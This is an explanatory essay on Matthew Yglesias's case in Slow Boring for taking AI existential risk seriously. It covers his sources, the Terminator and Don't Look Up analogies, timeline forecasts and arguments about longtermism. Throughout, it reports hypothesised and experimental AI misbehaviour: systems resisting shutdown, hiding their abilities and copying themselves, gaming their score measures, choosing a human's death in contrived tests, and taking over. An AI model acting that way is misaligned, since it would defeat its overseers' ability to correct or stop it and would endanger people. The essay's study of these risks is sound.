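# Matthew Yglesias's case in Slow Boring for taking AI existential risk seriously

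## Yglesias, Slow Boring and the people who persuaded him

Matthew Yglesias (born 1981) is an American journalist who writes about politics and economics. He started a blog in 2002 while studying philosophy at Harvard, wrote for *The American Prospect*, *The Atlantic* and *Slate*, and co-founded the news site Vox in 2014. In November 2020 he left Vox to write Slow Boring, a newsletter with four columns a week and a Friday mailbag, mostly on American public policy. Its name comes from Max Weber's description of politics as a "slow boring of hard boards". AI is a secondary subject there, but Yglesias has argued in several essays that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction, and that the possibility deserves serious attention. He has no technical training in the field and counts himself among the non-technical people who have to decide what to make of it.

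### The ideas at issue

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Torres (2017), in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, calls the second possibility the "irreversible decline of civilization". A war or plague from which civilization recovers does not meet this definition, however many people it kills.

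Worries about existential risk from AI mainly concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual tasks a person can, and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all of them. They don't concern narrow AI, such as chess programs, which is good at one well-defined task. AGI might lead to superintelligence through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and those build better ones in turn.

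AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. Engineers can seldom specify these goals in full, so they train the system on something they can measure, and the system may score well without doing what they wanted. The case for worry requires both that AI become powerful enough to threaten everyone and that alignment fail, so someone can be sure that superintelligence is coming and still expect it to be safe.

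### How he came to the subject

Yglesias heard the argument as an interviewer when he hosted Kelsey Piper, a staff writer at Vox, on 12 March 2021 on *The Weeds*, a Vox policy podcast he still presented after leaving the company. Vox advertised the episode, *An A.I. wrote this title* (2021), by asking whether governments should regulate AI research more heavily or ban it. It also asked whether AI would turn out more like Skynet, the military computer that starts a nuclear war in the *Terminator* films, or more like the tobacco company Philip Morris. Yglesias played a clip from *Terminator 2* and, according to a transcript by the pseudonymous blogger skluug, asked Piper, "is that for real?" Piper disliked the comparison but thought the risk was real.

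Piper makes her fuller argument in *The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity*, an article first published in December 2018 that Vox listed alongside the episode. She begins by arguing that narrow AI is becoming less narrow. Researchers once wrote separate rules for each problem, such as detecting edges in a picture or evaluating a chess position. Now they use the same learning methods for images, language and games, and computing power, long the main constraint, keeps getting cheaper.

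She then turns to goals. In one experiment, researchers wanted simulated creatures to jump and measured how far their feet rose above the ground. The creatures grew into tall poles and did flips. In a video game, an AI player found a bug that made a key reappear and used it to run up its score. Piper's point is that the systems acted without malice and did well on the measure they had, which was the wrong one.

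To argue that AI could cause catastrophe and not just glitches, she relies on Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who argued in 2009 that almost any goal gives a system reason to gather resources and resist being switched off. A chess program that could foresee and prevent someone unplugging it would do so, because it can't win games while it is off. A capable system might also hide its abilities until it could no longer be shut down, or copy itself to other machines. Since many companies and governments will build such systems, everyone's safety depends on the least cautious of them.

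The evidence is weaker for the later steps of this argument. Researchers had seen score-gaming many times by 2018, and Victoria Krakovna of the AI company DeepMind had compiled a list of cases. Resistance to shutdown was still an inference about what goal-driven systems would do, and Piper could illustrate it only with odd behaviour in games. She also reported dissent from Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and had argued in print that experts do not regard superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity.

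Yglesias kept the outline of this but little of the detail. A search found no Slow Boring posts on AI risk from 2021, and the earliest it found was *The case for Terminator analogies*, from April 2022. There he uses Piper's distinction between narrow and general AI to dismiss the reassurance that today's systems only play board games. He also repeats her point that people have to worry about a dangerous AGI's design before they build it, because an attempt to disable it afterwards may come too late. He admits that he struggles to find anything tractable to write on the subject.

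Soon after the podcast, Yglesias recalls in *A simple plan to save the world from rogue A.I.* (2026), he talked with Holden Karnofsky about Karnofsky's "pivot to this topic". Yglesias had known him for years and had "always taken [him] very seriously". Karnofsky had co-founded GiveWell, which looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar, and then Open Philanthropy, a foundation that makes grants on similar principles. Both belong to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways to do good.

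To explain the pivot, Yglesias links to Karnofsky's post *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. Karnofsky puts the odds of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, at 10 percent or more by 2036, 50 percent by 2060 and two in three by 2100. His figures rest largely on a report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Cotra starts from how the cost of training an AI model grows with the size of the model and the difficulty of the task. She then estimates what it would cost to train a model as big as a human brain on the hardest things people do, and when someone could afford it.

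Karnofsky concedes most of what critics say about the method. It assumes brute trial and error, which he doubts anyone will use, and treats computing power as the only serious obstacle. He defends it as a way of setting limits. On Cotra's estimates, even absurdly large training runs would be affordable by 2060, so he would find it hard to sympathise with anyone who put the chance by then below 25 percent or above 75. The forecast erred on the slow side. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a date in the 2050s "no longer seems plausible", and current estimates mostly run from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

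These are the odds that the technology arrives, not that it does harm. Karnofsky makes a separate argument about harm, which he summarises in *Cold Takes on AI*, a guide to his blog. He says advanced AI would be like a new species, able to develop weapons, manipulate people and copy itself quickly. It would not need to be cleverer than people if its copies outnumbered them. He adds that such extreme outcomes may be far off.

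Yglesias seems to have been influenced less by any one of these estimates than by seeing Karnofsky, whom he trusted, change course. On timelines he calls himself "not so smart" and offers two observations of his own, which are a modest check on what his friends were telling him. The first is that computers have improved very fast before. The second is that AI seemed to be doing the same in the spring of 2022, when within about two weeks one program beat eight bridge champions, OpenAI released the image generator DALL-E 2 and Google released the language model PaLM.

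The third source is *Superintelligence* (2014), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom argues that intelligence and goals can vary independently, so a very capable system might pursue almost anything, but that most goals would lead it to seek resources and protect itself. He concludes that humanity has to get the first superintelligence right, because an unfriendly one would stop people from replacing it or changing its preferences. Yglesias recommends the book as a better treatment of the subject than any film, but admits that he "kinda skimmed it". Bostrom probably influenced him mostly through other people, such as Piper, whose article discusses the book and conveys much of its argument.

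### Trusting the people who worry

Yglesias bases his case on other people's testimony. He reports that many of "the smartest people I've met" consider alignment the most serious issue facing humanity, and he doesn't claim he can check their reasoning. In 2026 he describes himself as a generalist columnist who is reasonably well informed about the AI safety community, so he is claiming to know the people better than the technology.

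Relying on experts in this way is acceptable, since few readers can check a climate model or a drug trial either. But when a field is divided, a layman has to choose which experts to believe, and his conclusion depends mostly on that choice. Yglesias has trusted the wrong people before. As a student he supported the invasion of Iraq, and in 2010 he blamed the mistake partly on his faith in figures such as Hillary Clinton, Tony Blair and the analyst Kenneth Pollack.

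The people Yglesias cites on AI are not very independent of one another. In a footnote to *What's long-term about "longtermism"?*, from August 2022, he describes how Karnofsky and his GiveWell co-founder met Dustin Moskovitz, who had made a fortune at Facebook. Moskovitz funded their work and then began to look at larger causes, which is how Cotra came to be paid to study AI. Karnofsky's odds in turn depend on Cotra's report, so the two are close to a single source on AI timelines.

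Piper is close to the same circle. Her article draws on Bostrom, and the EA Handbook adopted it in 2020 as a reading on AI risk. A reader looking for a second opinion might easily have found 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation that interviewed Karnofsky about his series on "the most important century". In a later interview with him, 80,000 Hours disclosed that Open Philanthropy is its biggest supporter. Yglesias has ties to the circle too. Piper wrote for the site he had co-founded, Karnofsky was an old acquaintance, and Slow Boring gives a tenth of its proceeds to GiveWell's charities.

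To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a reader gives the danger a 5 percent chance of being real, and each of three witnesses is three times as likely to warn of it if it is real as if it is not. If the three reached their views separately, the odds triple three times, from 1:19 to 27:19, and the reader ends up at about 59 percent. If two of them are only repeating the third's conclusion, the odds triple once, to 3:19, or about 14 percent. The real case lies somewhere between these extremes, since Karnofsky and Piper plainly did some thinking of their own, but three people who have read the same books and talked to each other should still move a reader less than three strangers would.

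The overlap weakens Yglesias's case less than it might, because he claims so little. In the August 2022 essay he calls the danger "a contentious empirical claim" and asserts in his own voice only that the problem is worth taking seriously and that the people working on it are not cranks. Even a probability of 14 percent would be more than enough to support that. But a reader who started at one in ten thousand would still be below three in a thousand after hearing three fully independent witnesses. The overlap matters most to such a reader, because hearing from a few more people in the same network would change that estimate very little.

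Support also comes from outside the network. Alan Turing expected machines to take control eventually, and his wartime colleague I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, decades before effective altruism existed. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, has publicly sided with the worriers. The most useful source for Yglesias may be a sceptic, Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist. Piper quotes him as saying that people should think about an AI uprising and design precautions even if it is very unlikely and very far off. Because LeCun rejects the alarm, his rough agreement with Yglesias's conclusion is worth more than another endorsement from a friend of Karnofsky's.

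People in the network may share a view because they belong to the same movement, or they may have joined the movement because they already found the view convincing. Karnofsky's history counts a little in his favour, since he built his reputation on comparing charities and came to AI later. But his ties to the industry have grown closer. His wife, Daniela Amodei, is president of the AI company Anthropic, and the notes to a podcast episode, *The most important century (with Holden Karnofsky)* (2025), list him as a member of its technical staff. It is hard to say which way these ties would bias him, because a company gains when the public thinks its product is powerful but loses if governments decide the product is too dangerous to sell.

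In September 2026 Yglesias answered a cruder complaint about his sources, that the people who have worried longest are "big weirdos". He agrees that they are. He argues that most people find it natural that a superior non-human intelligence might be dangerous, but that building a career on that thought when superintelligence seemed far-fetched was by definition eccentric. The people who did so then showed "a lot of foresight about technology and business" and became very rich. He notes that the founders of successful longshot companies also tend to be odd, for similar reasons. He asks sceptics to argue with the thesis rather than the personalities.

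This answers the charge of weirdness. It also gives his case a better basis, because a layman can check a track record without understanding the technology. People who bet early on AI were right that it would become powerful and valuable, at a time when many experts were dismissive. That record bears on whether AGI will arrive, but much less on whether alignment will fail, since an investor who expected AI to be both powerful and harmless would have made the same money. The sample is also somewhat selective, because it leaves out the worriers whose companies failed.

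The reply also does little about the overlap. Yglesias has widened his circle since 2021, and he now points to employees at Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google and Meta who believe their work might kill everyone. Unlike Piper and Bostrom, these employees know the systems first-hand. But he also explains that fear of the technology was a large part of why people founded the modern AI industry, so some of these employees will have been worried before they were hired. Engineers who became worried only after starting the job would be better witnesses.

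## The film analogies: The Terminator and Don't Look Up

Yglesias wrote about films and human extinction twice in early 2022. The first essay, *"Don't Look Up" and the cinema of existential risk*, came out in January. It discusses a Netflix satire in which scientists find a comet heading for Earth and have a workable plan to deflect it, but lose out to celebrity gossip and lobbyists. The director Adam McKay, his co-author David Sirota and the star Leonardo DiCaprio all said the film was about climate change. Yglesias thinks the comet is a bad metaphor for climate change, but that the film works very well if the comet is taken literally.

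Tackling climate change requires people to make sacrifices now, largely to spare people in other countries later. Even those who care most about it disagree about remedies, and many environmental groups oppose the nuclear power and carbon capture that Yglesias favours. A comet does its damage all at once, and preparing for one involves hardly any trade-offs, since the government only has to tell NASA to track comets better and fund the work. Yglesias takes his facts from Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies existential risk. Ord says that comets are harder to find and deflect than asteroids, and that about as many comets as asteroids are big enough to wipe out humanity.

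Yglesias extends the point to supervolcanoes and pandemics. He argues that such threats sound "weird" because if they struck often, nobody would be left to discuss them. Ordinary politics deals with things that happen all the time, so no party or lobby takes up these rare threats, and a candidate who campaigned on supervolcanoes would get laughed at. Even Covid had done little to change this. A $60 billion biodefence plan that President Biden supported failed to get into either the infrastructure bill or the defence bill.

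He never mentions AI, and comes closest when he recommends Ord's book *The Precipice*, which puts the risk from AI over the next century at about one in ten, higher than any other risk. So the essay supports only the general premise that a danger's strangeness is poor evidence against it. A year later, the physicist Max Tegmark applied the film to AI in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (2023). He imagines an asteroid that half of all astronomers give at least a 10 percent chance of causing extinction, and cites a survey in which half of AI researchers gave AI at least that chance.

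By Yglesias's own test, AI is only partly like the comet. It could cause sudden, unprecedented harm, but holding it back means giving up large benefits, the sort of trade-off that makes climate change hard. Tegmark replies that some characters in the film also want to keep the comet because it is valuable. Their scheme fails, though, while people already benefit from AI. The evidence also differs. As a reader of the essay pointed out, other astronomers could confirm a comet's orbit within weeks, whereas Tegmark's survey records opinions. The same reader thought that journalists exaggerate threats from space, and that a realistic film would show a public that had stopped listening after years of false alarms. AI researchers similarly complain about the press, usually about pictures of the Terminator.

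### Skynet, step by step

Yglesias defends the comparison in his Slow Boring essay of 12 April 2022. He builds on skluug's *AI risk is like Terminator; stop saying it's not* (2022), a blog post from five weeks earlier that used Yglesias's podcast with Piper as its example. skluug reduces the worry to two claims, that people may eventually build AI more powerful than they are and that this AI may not share their goals. Both are plausible enough to make a good film plot, and skluug sees no reason to be embarrassed by the overlap.

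Both writers set aside most of what happens on screen. *The Terminator* and *Terminator 2* are mainly about androids that travel back in time to kill or protect the future leader of a human resistance. Yglesias, who has seen each film dozens of times, focuses on the backstory, in which Skynet starts a nuclear war to exterminate humanity.

In the first film, a resistance fighter explains that people trusted Skynet "to run it all", and that it then saw everyone as a threat, including its own side. Yglesias adds that Skynet had been instructed to eliminate threats, which the fighter doesn't mention, and that it applied the instruction too broadly. On this reading, Skynet resembles the simulated jumpers in Piper's article. The dialogue fits both this reading and skluug's, which treats the same line as a case of instrumental convergence, the usual name for Omohundro's argument about self-protection.

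Terminator 2 fits skluug's account better. The military lets computers fly its bombers, and they do it perfectly, so it hands over nuclear decisions too. Skynet learns "at a geometric rate" and becomes self-aware, and its operators panic and try to switch it off. It then fires missiles at Russia because it knows the Russian counterattack will kill its enemies at home.

Most of Skynet's story has a counterpart in the alignment argument. People give a system control over large tasks because it did well on small ones, its abilities grow faster than its makers expect, and they try to correct it too late. Stuart Russell's 2016 Scientific American article *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* has a domestic version of the shutdown scene, in which a coffee-fetching robot disables its own off switch for the same reason as the chess program in Piper's article. The robot reasons much as Skynet does,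 though Russell calls Hollywood's evil machine consciousness "just silly" in the same article.

Piper could only infer such behaviour in 2018. By October 2025 there was experimental evidence of it, according to Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI. *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) quotes him as saying that models forced to choose between their goals and a person's life "might choose the death of the human". The experiments show that a model can make that choice, but because the situations were contrived, they don't show how often it would do so in ordinary use.

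Yglesias adds a geopolitical argument that skluug does not make. In *Terminator 2*, Sarah Connor tries to prevent the war by destroying the research that will lead to Skynet, but the third film reveals that she only delayed it. Yglesias thinks this is right, because the American, Russian and Chinese militaries compete, and none will give up a line of research while the others continue. An American ban would leave the work to China. The militaries would also refuse to build in a rule against harming people, since they want weapons that kill. He concludes that someone has to solve the technical problem of making a superintelligent AGI safe.

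This moves too quickly, because Yglesias has ruled out sabotage and a ban in one country but not an agreement among the rivals. He mentions the Turing Police, who enforce a ban on AGI in William Gibson's novels, and dismisses an American rule of that kind as unilateral disarmament. A Slow Boring reader replied that Gibson's ban rests on an international treaty. Nate Soares, a prominent advocate of stopping superintelligence, similarly tells listeners of Bateman and Soares's *Will AI Kill Us All?* (2025) that the United States, China and other countries should stop it together.

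A pre-emptive global ban of this kind would face serious obstacles. Butterick (2026), in *Big AI to humanity*, observes that no technology has ever been subject to one. Countries agreed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons only after decades of competing to build them. The same rivalry is a problem for a technical solution, because a safe design protects nobody if a competitor finds it too slow or costly and builds something else. Yglesias partly recognises this when he imagines a researcher explaining that safe systems must also "preempt dangerous misaligned ones". Another reader asked how that could work with China and Russia building their own systems, which the essay doesn't answer.

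### Where the films mislead

The films make self-awareness the turning point, and Yglesias follows them when he asks whether it is plausible that Skynet "becomes self-aware". In *Are you saying machines will become conscious?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky separate two meanings of the term, having experiences and having an accurate model of oneself. They expect a superintelligence to model itself very well but don't think it would need to feel anything. Skynet would need some of that ability to model itself in order to foresee its own shutdown.

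In the films, Skynet also sets out to kill people, though skluug is right that it doesn't hate them. The more common worry is about an AI that is indifferent to people. If such an AI uses the world's resources for its own ends, Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking, "we tend to die as a side effect". Tegmark compares this with the West African black rhino, which people drove extinct not because they hated rhinos but because they had other uses for its habitat and horns. A viewer of *Terminator 2* could reasonably conclude that Skynet would have left everyone alone if nobody had tried to shut it down, but leaving an indifferent AI alone would not protect people.

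The film also shows people fighting the machines on fairly even terms, which its plot requires. skluug concedes that a real superintelligence would probably leave them no chance, so "worse than Terminator" is the accurate description on that point. skluug also concedes that a single system seizing power quickly is only one of the scenarios researchers discuss. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, for example, describes a society that comes to rely on many AI systems and breaks down when they fail together.

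### The quarrel over the comparison

Piper complained on the podcast that people picture robots with "a deep loathing for humanity" and find the subject ridiculous. Yudkowsky had said in 2018 that everyone in the debate was annoyed with journalists who illustrate it with the Terminator. skluug replies to both that the loathing isn't in the films. This is correct about the script, but Piper was describing what audiences remember, and Yglesias says most people remember Arnold Schwarzenegger getting into fights.

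skluug suspects that the real motive is a fear of looking silly. People think the plot of *The Terminator* is crazy, advocates don't want to sound crazy, so they deny the resemblance. skluug considers this dishonest and also short-sighted, because much of what sounds crazy about the film is that an AI exterminates humanity, and the advocates are about to say that this could happen. A listener who hears "it's not like *The Terminator*" and then a description of something very like it will wonder what the speaker is hiding.

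The second point is stronger than the first. Whether one thing is "like" another is partly a matter of judgement, so someone who stresses the differences isn't necessarily lying. Whether to make the comparison also depends on the audience. An official with two minutes to decide if a subject is worth a meeting may stop listening at the word Skynet, while a stranger at a party may grasp the idea fastest that way.

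Yglesias also argues against researchers who rejected the worry itself. He attacks *Why Terminator*, a BBC News article about the 2019 release of *Terminator: Dark Fate*. In it, Edward Grefenstette of Facebook says uncontrollable, all-powerful AI is "not going to happen". Bengio, then a sceptic, says that superintelligent systems are very far off and that current systems couldn't control the body of a mouse. Yglesias calls the remarks about bodies a red herring, since a computer can obviously fire a missile. For him, the question is whether a computer could become capable enough to decide to fire one.

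Yglesias also argues that because the films annoy complacent researchers, researchers who do worry should embrace them as a way of engaging the public. The annoyance is some evidence that the films influence people, but poor evidence that they inform them, because sceptics would complain about an inaccurate film as readily as about an effective one. BBC News compares the films to *Jaws*, which made people more afraid of sharks than the danger warranted. The people who worried were annoyed too, and if Piper, Yudkowsky and Russell dislike the comparison as much as Grefenstette does, we can't tell from their dislike which side the comparison helps.

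Yglesias had a stronger case when he called these researchers complacent, and one of them later more or less agreed. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio writes that he read Russell's book on the problem before its publication in 2019 and understood the argument, but kept "looking the other way". He changed his mind in the winter and spring of 2023 after using ChatGPT and GPT-4, and he does not mention films as an influence. His estimate of when human-level AI would arrive fell from decades or centuries to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 percent confidence. He now objects when people ridicule such concerns as science fiction, since nuclear power and spaceflight were once science fiction too.

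Matthew Butterick, a writer and lawyer who is suing several AI companies, makes a different objection. In *Domination* (2024), he describes a "Skynet fallacy". He argues that filmmakers choose plots because they are interesting to watch, and that plots chosen this way are inherently unlikely. No sensible machine, for example, would use humanoid soldiers to fight when cheaper methods were available. *Extinction-level capitalism* (2026) develops the point and criticises "a well-known journalist", apparently Yglesias, for wanting more Terminator analogies. Butterick thinks most realistic AI risks will be slow and boring, such as people losing political power once their work no longer has economic value.

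The argument about plots works against the androids, which Yglesias had already conceded. It works less well against the backstory, which takes a few lines of dialogue and hardly appears on screen. A film's existence isn't evidence for or against its premise, so the probability has to be estimated from something else. Butterick considers a catastrophe from misaligned goals much more likely than one from malign machines, and Yglesias sees misaligned goals in Skynet.

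His complaint about attention is harder to answer. Yglesias thinks one merit of the comparison is that it separates extinction from algorithmic bias and lost jobs. But for someone who thinks political decay is probable and extinction is a remote possibility, this separation is a reason to drop the comparison.

### Whether a mass audience matters

A student interested in AI safety prompted the essay by complaining to Yglesias that few of his able classmates had heard of the subject. Yglesias was "not really sure" that this was a serious problem, and he says more than once that the value of reaching the public isn't obvious to him. He advises anyone who does want to reach the public to start from something people already know.

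Most people have seen films like these. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020) cites a 2016 CBS News survey in which only 19 percent of respondents hadn't seen any of several AI films, such as *The Terminator*. It is less clear that comparing AI risk to these films changes what people think. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist, found that support for a campaign against autonomous weapons didn't change when she called them "killer robots", because people found the weapons frightening under either name. If the same is true of AI risk, both sides have overestimated how much the comparison matters.

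Plain argument can change people's minds, at least briefly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a talk and two-sided conversation at Harvard, after which the audience's median estimate of existential risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50 to 70 percent. People less familiar with the subject shifted more. But an audience with a starting median of 50 percent is hardly representative of the general public, and their new opinions may not last.

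The best precedent for films building support for action on a risk comes from asteroids. In Ord's account, which skluug quotes, a comet struck Jupiter, *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* followed, and asteroid tracking won lasting support from both American parties. News of the real collision also helped, and Ord was not optimistic about repeating the success with other risks.

Yglesias would still like to see more popular stories about AI, and he suggests filming Isaac Asimov's novel *The Caves of Steel*. Asimov's robots obey three laws, one of which forbids them to harm a person or let a person come to harm through inaction. Researchers consider the laws useless as a solution. A robot that took the inaction clause literally would interfere constantly to prevent tiny risks, and one that took it loosely would need human judgement to know when it applied, which nobody knows how to program. Yglesias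 accepts this, and thinks a hit film would let journalists explain why the laws fail and lead some of the audience to read about alignment.

As one of his readers pointed out, Hollywood had already put the Three Laws in a hit film, *I, Robot*, in 2004. Eighteen years later, the student's classmates still hadn't heard of AI safety. That counts somewhat against the plan, though curious viewers had much less to read in 2004. Tegmark's Future of Life Institute has since tried a more direct approach, a short film about the United States and China putting AI into their nuclear command systems. Tegmark told TIME that the film was meant to show how AI could escalate a conflict faster than people could calm it.

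More such stories may do harm that Yglesias could hardly have foreseen in 2022, because AI companies train their models on what people write. For *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained language models on varying amounts of text about AI behaving badly or well. Adding documents about misaligned AI made the models behave worse, while adding ones about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment score from 45 to 9 percent. Later training weakened these effects but didn't remove them. The researchers added synthetic documents in bulk, so one more film would probably make little difference. Still, *The Caves of Steel*, whose robot detective is decent and helpful, seems safer than another *Terminator*.

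## The arguments from ordinary values and from technology's mixed record

In August 2022, four months after the Terminator essay, Yglesias argued that people don't need unusual moral views to worry about AI. He had just read *What We Owe the Future* by Will MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism. The book defends longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority because so many people may live in it. Many people who worked on AI risk called themselves longtermists, so it was easy to assume that worrying about AI depended on accepting longtermism. Yglesias admitted that he had presented it that way himself.

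In Slow Boring, Yglesias explained that he now thought this was a mistake. The people in question believe there is a significant chance that current AI research will cause human extinction "within the next 20 to 40 years". That claim is very controversial, but the controversy is about what will happen. Anyone who accepts the claim will hardly need persuading that people should try to prevent extinction.

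### The parasite and the roof

Effective altruism began by challenging people's values. Its founders asked residents of rich countries to care more about strangers abroad and to give where the money would save the most lives. Someone who donates to the National Aquarium in Baltimore probably knows that mosquito nets would save more lives, and has decided, with or without much thought, that saving the most lives isn't their goal.

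Yglesias then imagines that someone looking into a mosquito-net programme discovers a new malaria parasite that is very likely to wipe out humanity within the lifetimes of people now alive. The discoverer would have to convince everyone that the parasite was real, but not that the worldview behind the research was right, because the aquarium's donors would want the parasite stopped too.

He thinks AI is a similar case, and he relies on Ajeya Cotra's forecasts. In her 2020 report, her median date for transformative AI was about 2050, and by 2022 she had moved it to 2040. She also believed that, without specific countermeasures, the companies' research would probably lead eventually to a takeover by AI systems. Yglesias paraphrases her view as malevolent AIs probably taking over "before your new roof needs to be replaced".

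The paraphrase is too strong. A median of 2040 means a 50% chance that the technology arrives by then. If there is a two-in-three chance that a takeover would follow, the chance of both by 2040 is at most one in three, and some takeovers might leave people alive. His argument would still hold if the chance were far lower than one in three.

One reader compared these columns to warnings about Zorp the Surveyor, the destroyer of worlds awaited by a cult in the sitcom *Parks and Recreation*. The joke is about whether to believe the prophecy, so it doesn't rebut Yglesias's point about values. It does show that the parasite comparison makes the AI warning seem better supported than it is, because scientists could check the parasite as they could a comet's orbit, while Cotra could offer only a model and her judgement.

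### What happened to Cotra's forecast

Yglesias wrote that Cotra moved her forecast from 2050 to 2040 because of "recent real-world progress". But in a passage quoted by a commenter on Astral Codex Ten, Cotra said the change came mostly from thinking and talking with people, "rather than updates from events in the world". Her revision was therefore weaker evidence than Yglesias supposed, though events later justified it.

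According to Astral Codex Ten, her original date was too late mainly because she assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30 percent more efficient each year, when the real figure was about 200 percent. Together with smaller errors, this meant that effective computing power grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold, a gap that compounds to a factor of about 230 over five years. A later version of her model, run with the corrected figures, gives 2030.

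Cotra's expectations have moved in the same direction. In an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in October 2025, she said that in the early 2030s AI would probably outdo the best human experts at any job done remotely from a computer. This milestone is narrower than transformative AI, so the date isn't strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

In January 2026, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, she gave odds for the end of the year: 10 percent that AI would fully automate AI research, 5 percent that it would beat the leading expert in every field, and 0.5 percent that people would permanently lose control of it. She also guessed that by December the best model would manage about half of the programming tasks that take a person 24 hours. By March she thought this was much too low. A model released in February had already reached roughly 12 hours, and in the newsletter's *Revisiting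 a prediction ten months early* (2026) she raised her guess to over 100 hours. She kept the odds of fully automated AI research that year at 10 percent, but thought it a lot more likely within three to five years.

The biggest change came in November. METR, the research group where Cotra now works, had investigated Anthropic and found that its AI had improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. METR thought automation was probably the main reason the faster pace was continuing. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much AI must be helping the company's researchers. Progress comes from computing power as well as better software, so doubling its overall pace requires software to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding those improvements takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the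 two matter equally and only labour increases, labour must grow by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times. Discoveries also get harder as the easy ones run out, so she estimates that labour must grow roughly tenfold.

She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Some considered forecasts come close to that. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI to make human AI researchers dispensable in 2027. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

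Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, replies that METR measured only the automation of AI research. Getting from there to superiority in every field may require data from outside AI, which a faster research team can't invent. Ege Erdil, a forecaster who expects slower progress, sees around a 20 percent chance that AI will be more competent than any human expert before 2029, according to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. In 2022, Yglesias had quoted 2040 as a startlingly early date for a similar milestone.

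Earlier forecast dates for advanced AI strengthen his argument about values, because a danger expected within a few years threatens the reader as well as her descendants. But the dates are for the technology, not for the harm. In January, Cotra thought AI was ten times more likely to surpass every expert that year than to escape human control for good.

### Counting lives

If AI had a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, a figure chosen only for illustration, the expected death toll among the 8 billion people now alive would be 800 million. At 1 percent, it would be 80 million. Neither figure counts people not yet born, so a person doesn't have to be a longtermist to think that reducing the risk deserves a great deal of effort in either case.

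Yglesias contrasts this with a case where the conclusion depends entirely on longtermist philosophy. Suppose climate change has a 0.001 percent chance of causing extinction, and killing half of humanity, as the villain Thanos does with a snap of his fingers in the *Avengers* films, would cut that chance to 0.0001 percent. He says "a certain kind of longtermist logic" favours the snap.

Yglesias doesn't do the calculation. The snap kills 4 billion people and lowers the chance of extinction by nine in a million. For the 4 billion survivors, that reduction saves 36,000 lives in expectation, so on ordinary values the snap is monstrous. For the expected lives saved to match the deaths, about 440 trillion future lives would have to be at stake. Yglesias's own estimate of the lives lost to extinction over the next 10,000 years is hundreds of billions, which is too small by a factor of around a thousand.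 The snap is justified only if the future population is assumed to be much larger, as in Nick Bostrom's essay *Astronomical Waste*, where a humanity that settles space could number far more than 10²³. Even then, one has to accept that creating a life is as good as saving one and that no rule forbids killing people to achieve a better total.

Yglesias gets another number wrong when he explains longtermism. He uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison between a nuclear war that kills everyone and one that leaves a few survivors able to rebuild. Yglesias says the smaller war kills 99.9 percent of humanity and leaves 70 million people, but 0.1 percent of humanity is about 8 million. Parfit's own example was a war that kills 99 percent, which would leave about 80 million people today, so Yglesias probably had the right number of survivors but the wrong percentage. The error doesn't affect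 Parfit's argument, since 8 million people could also rebuild.

Holden Karnofsky, whose views did much to persuade Yglesias, draws the line in about the same place. In Cold Takes' *Debating myself on whether extra lives lived*, he says the risk from AI would be worth focusing on even with "much more modest estimates" of how many people it affects. He is less convinced that anyone should work on such risks if they were very small. So the case for focusing on AI can leave out future people only if the probability of catastrophe is fairly high. At 0.001 percent, the expected toll among people alive today is 80,000, fewer than many ordinary diseases kill in a year, and a case for putting AI ahead of those diseases would have to count future people.

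### Whether AI comes first

Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters who now expect automated AI research in 2027, tested the claim in 2022 by counting only people alive today and comparing costs. He started from a rough estimate that spending $3 billion over 30 years would reduce the risk from 10 percent to 9.9 percent. That would save 8 million lives in expectation at about $375 each, compared with about $4,500 per life saved with mosquito nets.

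By these figures, AI work saves a life for far less than the nets do. But Lifland also estimated that work on animal welfare costs about $450 for the equivalent of saving one human life, and he thought all these figures could be off by a factor of ten or even a hundred. He concluded that ranking AI risk clearly first may well require counting future people. Diminishing returns strengthen his point. If the next few billion dollars spent on AI risk did only a tenth as much good as the first, the cost would rise to $3,750 a life, nearly the same as for the nets.

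Yglesias replied that the idea of prioritising is "a little bit fake". He said he already did almost everything he could about AI risk, which was very little. He could vouch for the problem and the people working on it, but doing so in every column would only bore readers. When he asked people closer to the work for policy ideas, they mostly had none. He had written more about pandemics because he had specific policies to recommend, not because he thought pandemics were more likely to end the world. He had also never seen anyone claim to need another $75 million for a plan that would probably prevent extinction, and he was sure that such a person would get the money.

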